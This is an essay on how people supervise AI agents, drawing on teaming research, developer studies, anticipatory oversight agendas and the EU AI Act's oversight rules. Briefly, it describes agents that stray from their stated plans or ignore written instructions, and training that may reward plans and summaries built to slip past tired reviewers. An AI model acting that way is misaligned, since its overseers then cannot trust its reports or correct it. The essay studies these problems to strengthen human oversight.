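*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) sets out what people need to work together.

1. Shared goals: everyone agrees, usually without saying so, to put the joint task ahead of their own short-term aims and to give notice before dropping out.
2. Mutual predictability: each can tell roughly what the others will do.
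3. Mutual directability: each can change what the others are doing as conditions change.
4. Common ground: they share enough knowledge and assumptions to understand one another's signals, and they repair gaps when they find them.

Common ground takes constant work. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander still called one of his staff to check that they had seen it, because the display didn't show who had noticed.

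Johnson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2004 paper, distinguish hard from soft interdependence. Interdependence is hard when one party cannot continue without the other, as when a computer needs approval to act. It is soft when help is optional, as when someone mentions that they are running late. They think soft interdependence separates great teams from good ones. Supervisory control, as they describe it, leaves little room for soft interdependence, because the person hands over a task and the machine ideally finishes it without help.

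The table compares three machines with the four conditions.

| Condition | Autopilot | Route-setting software | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | Holds the targets the crew sets, but may reach its limits without notice | Minimises weighted delay, which may not be the signaller's aim | Can discuss the task, but may misread or widen it |
| Mutual predictability | Simple modes are predictable; complex ones surprise pilots | Shows a route only after setting it | Can show a plan first, but may depart from it |
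| Mutual directability | Crew can change targets or disconnect it | Signaller has a few crude controls | User can redirect it in plain language, and it can ask questions |
| Common ground | Shares flight data, but not the crew's reasons | Shares the timetable and train positions, but little else | Shares files and conversation, but may lose track in long sessions |

The autopilot is worst at warning of trouble, because it can mask a problem such as ice on a wing by compensating for it until it no longer can. A human co-pilot would mention the problem well before letting go of the controls. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that such alarms tend to sound too early or too late.

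The route-setting software meets the conditions least well. It can keep giving priority to a train that the signaller knows is stuck, so the signaller has to do nearly all the coordinating.

Coding agents come closest to being teammates. In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought the best one could hope for was a machine team member like a young child or a novice, who takes words literally and misses nuance. That view is partly out of date, since agents can now negotiate a goal and explain a choice in ordinary language. But Klein and colleagues also warned that making a machine more adaptable might make it less predictable, and that warning still applies to coding agents.

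### The case for teammates

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report concerned mainly with military work, argues for the teammate model.

1. A team is a group whose members have their own roles and depend on one another to reach a common goal. They need not all be human, since soldiers have long worked with animals.
2. An AI system can be a member if it works with some independence and the others' work depends on its own. A helmet or a map cannot.
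3. People who coordinate as a team can do better than the same people working separately, and decades of research describe how they do it.
4. The more capable a machine is, the more coordination it needs.
5. Designers should therefore treat AI systems as teammates and apply what researchers know about teams.

The first two steps depend largely on a rather generous definition. Route-setting software has a role, works independently and affects everything the signaller does, yet it is a poor partner by the standards of Klein and colleagues. The committee accepts that current AI falls well short of being an effective teammate, and wants designers to use the standards as a target.

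The argument depends most on its third step, which has the least support. The National Academies list as a research gap whether models of human teams, or of people working with animals, suit teams that include AI at all.

The committee also describes an experiment in which a synthetic teammate helped two people control a remotely piloted aircraft. It could communicate in restricted English but did not anticipate what its teammates needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. They also picked up its habits, and coordination broke down across the whole team. A test of how well the machine did its own job could easily have missed this, so ideas from team research are useful for finding faults. The experiment does not settle whether the methods that improve human teams would also correct those faults.

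### Three objections

In *Human Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2021) rejects the idea that autonomous machines can replace human responsibility, and in *Hitting the Books* he adds that computers are not responsible participants in law or morals. The committee replies that team members need not have equal responsibilities or authority. This settles the question of definition, since a search dog bears no legal responsibility either and is still a useful member of a rescue team. But people who think of an agent as a colleague may still feel less responsible for its work than they are.

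Another objection is that calling a machine a "teammate" invites unwarranted trust. Shneiderman asks whether users "will be misled, deceived, and disappointed", and prefers names such as "supertool" and "tele-bot", which make clear that a person is in control. The committee partly agrees, and considers it misleading to give AI systems human-like features. Evidence that a name alone does harm is harder to find. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan found that believing a pump's controller was human made little difference to how trust developed. But that controller did not talk, and a talking agent called a teammate might well have a stronger effect.

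The third objection concerns the authority to stop the machine. If a person and a machine can direct each other and negotiate over goals, one of them must have the final say when they disagree. Johnson and colleagues find a gap in the ten-level scale on this point. At level 6, the computer informs the person in time to stop it, but the functions listed for that level do not include stopping.

Most supporters of teaming leave this authority with people. The committee does so on ethical grounds and because people work better when they are engaged. Communications of the ACM defends the term "co-pilot" for a similar reason, since a pilot can assign a co-pilot's duties and withdraw them. Tsamados (2024) goes further and treats control as a product of collaboration rather than exclusive human supervision. That may describe how people and machines usually keep a process under control, but a machine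 should still stop whenever a person orders it to.

Being able to stop a machine helps little if the person cannot tell when to stop it. The committee cites a NATO working group that listed five things a person needs for meaningful control: freedom to choose, a way to affect the machine, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the machine will do. The last two are close to common ground and predictability. A designer could therefore satisfy most of both camps with an agent that stops when told and reports its plans and difficulties as a good colleague would, though calling it a teammate would add little to the design.

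### When the machine plans for itself

In Sheridan's scheme, the supervisor plans a task and teaches the computer to carry it out. An AI agent instead works out its own steps from a goal stated in ordinary language, so the supervisor cannot know them in advance. The agent may also misunderstand the goal and still carry out every step correctly.

In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues studied how this changes the supervisor's work. They watched 19 developers, with 3 to 26 years' experience, each spend about 40 minutes using their own agents on tasks from their own projects. The developers thought aloud as they worked, then drew diagrams of how they supervise. Park and colleagues used the sessions and diagrams to turn Sheridan's five functions into seven stages.

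| Sheridan's function | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Plan | Plan, which now includes the first instructions |
| Teach | Teach, but only to correct the agent |
| Monitor | Monitor, wait and review |
| Intervene | Teach again, or fix the work by hand |
| Learn | Update assets, such as instruction files |

One developer said "the planning itself was the teaching." The first round of teaching became part of planning because an agent can act directly on a plan in plain language.

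While the agent worked, some developers read its reasoning and watched its commands. Others left it alone for a while and planned another task, supervised another agent or watched YouTube. After it finished, the developers judged its work in a separate review, in which they read the code, ran tests and tried out the new feature.

If the review revealed a problem, they either told the agent what to change or made the change themselves, usually because explaining it would have taken longer. Either way, another review followed. If they noticed a fundamental problem while the agent was still running, they stopped it and returned to planning.

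British signallers could rarely get anyone to change their software, but a developer can update an agent's assets by writing a lesson into a file that the agent will use next time. This gives the developer more control, but they may forget the lesson once it is in the file, and then they would not have it when they next have to judge the agent's work unaided.

Park and colleagues showed the developers Sheridan's scheme before asking them to draw their diagrams, so the resemblance between the two is partly a result of the study's design. Forty minutes is also too short to show how people supervise a project that lasts for weeks.

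### Where the effort went

Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. In an initial sample of 30 discussions, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. About 33% of these concerned review, 21% updating assets, 18% planning, 11% teaching, 7% monitoring, 7% waiting and 4% fixing work by hand. Monitoring's share is small compared with the signallers, who spent about half of their time on it, though people do not necessarily write most about what takes most of their time.

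Developers in these discussions said they put more effort into planning so they would have less to watch and correct. They listed what the agent must not touch, defined the test that would count as success, and had a second agent look for gaps in the plan. They also had other agents do some of the reviewing. When an agent might ignore a written instruction, some developers used a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point, for instance to test each edit. Park and colleagues did not measure whether any of this reduced errors or saved time overall.

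*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found a similar pattern in interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. It describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. The developers rarely monitored in real time. Some who noticed a mistake midway found that correcting the agent did not get it back on track, so they had to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

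The two studies divide the work differently, partly because of their methods. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked what people did before, during and after a run, and their four kinds of oversight follow that order. They count configuring the agent as the start of supervision, whereas Park and colleagues put much of the configuring at the end, as a lesson from the last task.

The explanations for the lack of monitoring also differ. Dhanorkar and colleagues, who held their interviews in mid-2025, suspect that developers gave agents tasks too small to need watching. A year later, some of the Reddit users described agents that ran for days without interruption. Developers apparently skip monitoring when a run is either too short to need it or too long to watch.

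Supervision then depends on the plan and the review, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers took four shortcuts in review. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. The first shortcut undermines the move towards planning, because a good plan protects little if nobody checks that the agent followed it.

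The last shortcut reverses the usual account of trust. One developer who had never used a particular software library said that he would usually "have to trust the model". He trusted it because he had no practical way to check its work, not because the agent's record had convinced him that it was reliable.

### Supervising before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that much of supervision should happen before the agent acts. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, which runs to dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every action, she would gain little by delegating. Checking actions one at a time could also miss a pattern she would object to. Suppose the agent declines some meetings each day, always for a sensible reason. Over a week, most of the refusals fall on students, whom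 she cares about supervising, because students tend to ask at short notice.

A human assistant might have picked up her priorities from working in the group, or asked about them. Baum and colleagues think an AI agent cannot be relied on to do this, so the user has to make them explicit. They propose a written agenda with four kinds of content. For this agent, it might include:

- a purpose, such as keeping routine correspondence moving;
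- a limit, such as never forwarding unpublished manuscripts;
- a consideration to weigh, such as the importance of supervising students;
- a trigger for asking her, such as a second refusal to the same student.

She then inspects what the agent has done over a period and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues would keep intervention during a run, since the triggers determine when the agent must call her in.

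They also respond to the objection about responsibility. The user must explain and justify the agent's conduct to those it harms, even if her agenda was reasonable and she could not have foreseen the harm. She does not necessarily deserve blame. If the system failed to follow a sound agenda, its provider must also answer for what it did.

The proposal is persuasive about patterns that no single approval would reveal, but weaker on the first occurrence of a problem. A user who has not thought of the students in advance will discover the pattern only after the students have lost their meetings. Writing rules can also make users feel safer than they are, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge and Yan's experiment suggests. Baum and colleagues add that organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent if it cannot reliably follow such an agenda and be corrected through it.

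### Pushed out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more worried about the supervisor. They argue that overseeing an agent takes attention, judgement and knowledge of the work, and that prolonged use of AI weakens all three. Current designs make this worse by requiring the user to get a job done and oversee the agent at the same time, while the agent produces more text than anyone can read.

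They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, a tired user's careless approval counts as a success. Training may then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user even less careful.

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include having people record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Employers could also schedule breaks and regular periods of work without AI, and choose reviewers who do not benefit from approving the agent's actions. They admit that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

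Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. People seem to be adapting, but partly by watching less. It is less certain whether their judgement also deteriorates. Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on users' own reports and on research into other uses of AI, including a study of brain activity during essay writing. They have no long-term measurements of people who supervise agents, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

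Their concern still points to a problem with supervising in advance. A person needs to know the work well to foresee what could go wrong when writing an agenda, and to recognise mistakes when inspecting the results. Someone who only writes agendas may gradually lose that knowledge, just as Bainbridge's operators lost their skill at manual control. Regular work without the agent may therefore be as useful to people who plan as to people who have to take over.

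### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats the person as a supervisor. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Baum and colleagues explain that overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

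These duties apply only to systems that count as high-risk, so they do not cover every agent that plans for itself. They do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Baum and colleagues think that supervision in advance can help satisfy Article 14, but that regulators would have to judge each case separately. A written agenda could help a user monitor an agent and decide when to step in, but it could not replace the power to stop the agent, which the Act requires however well the user has planned.
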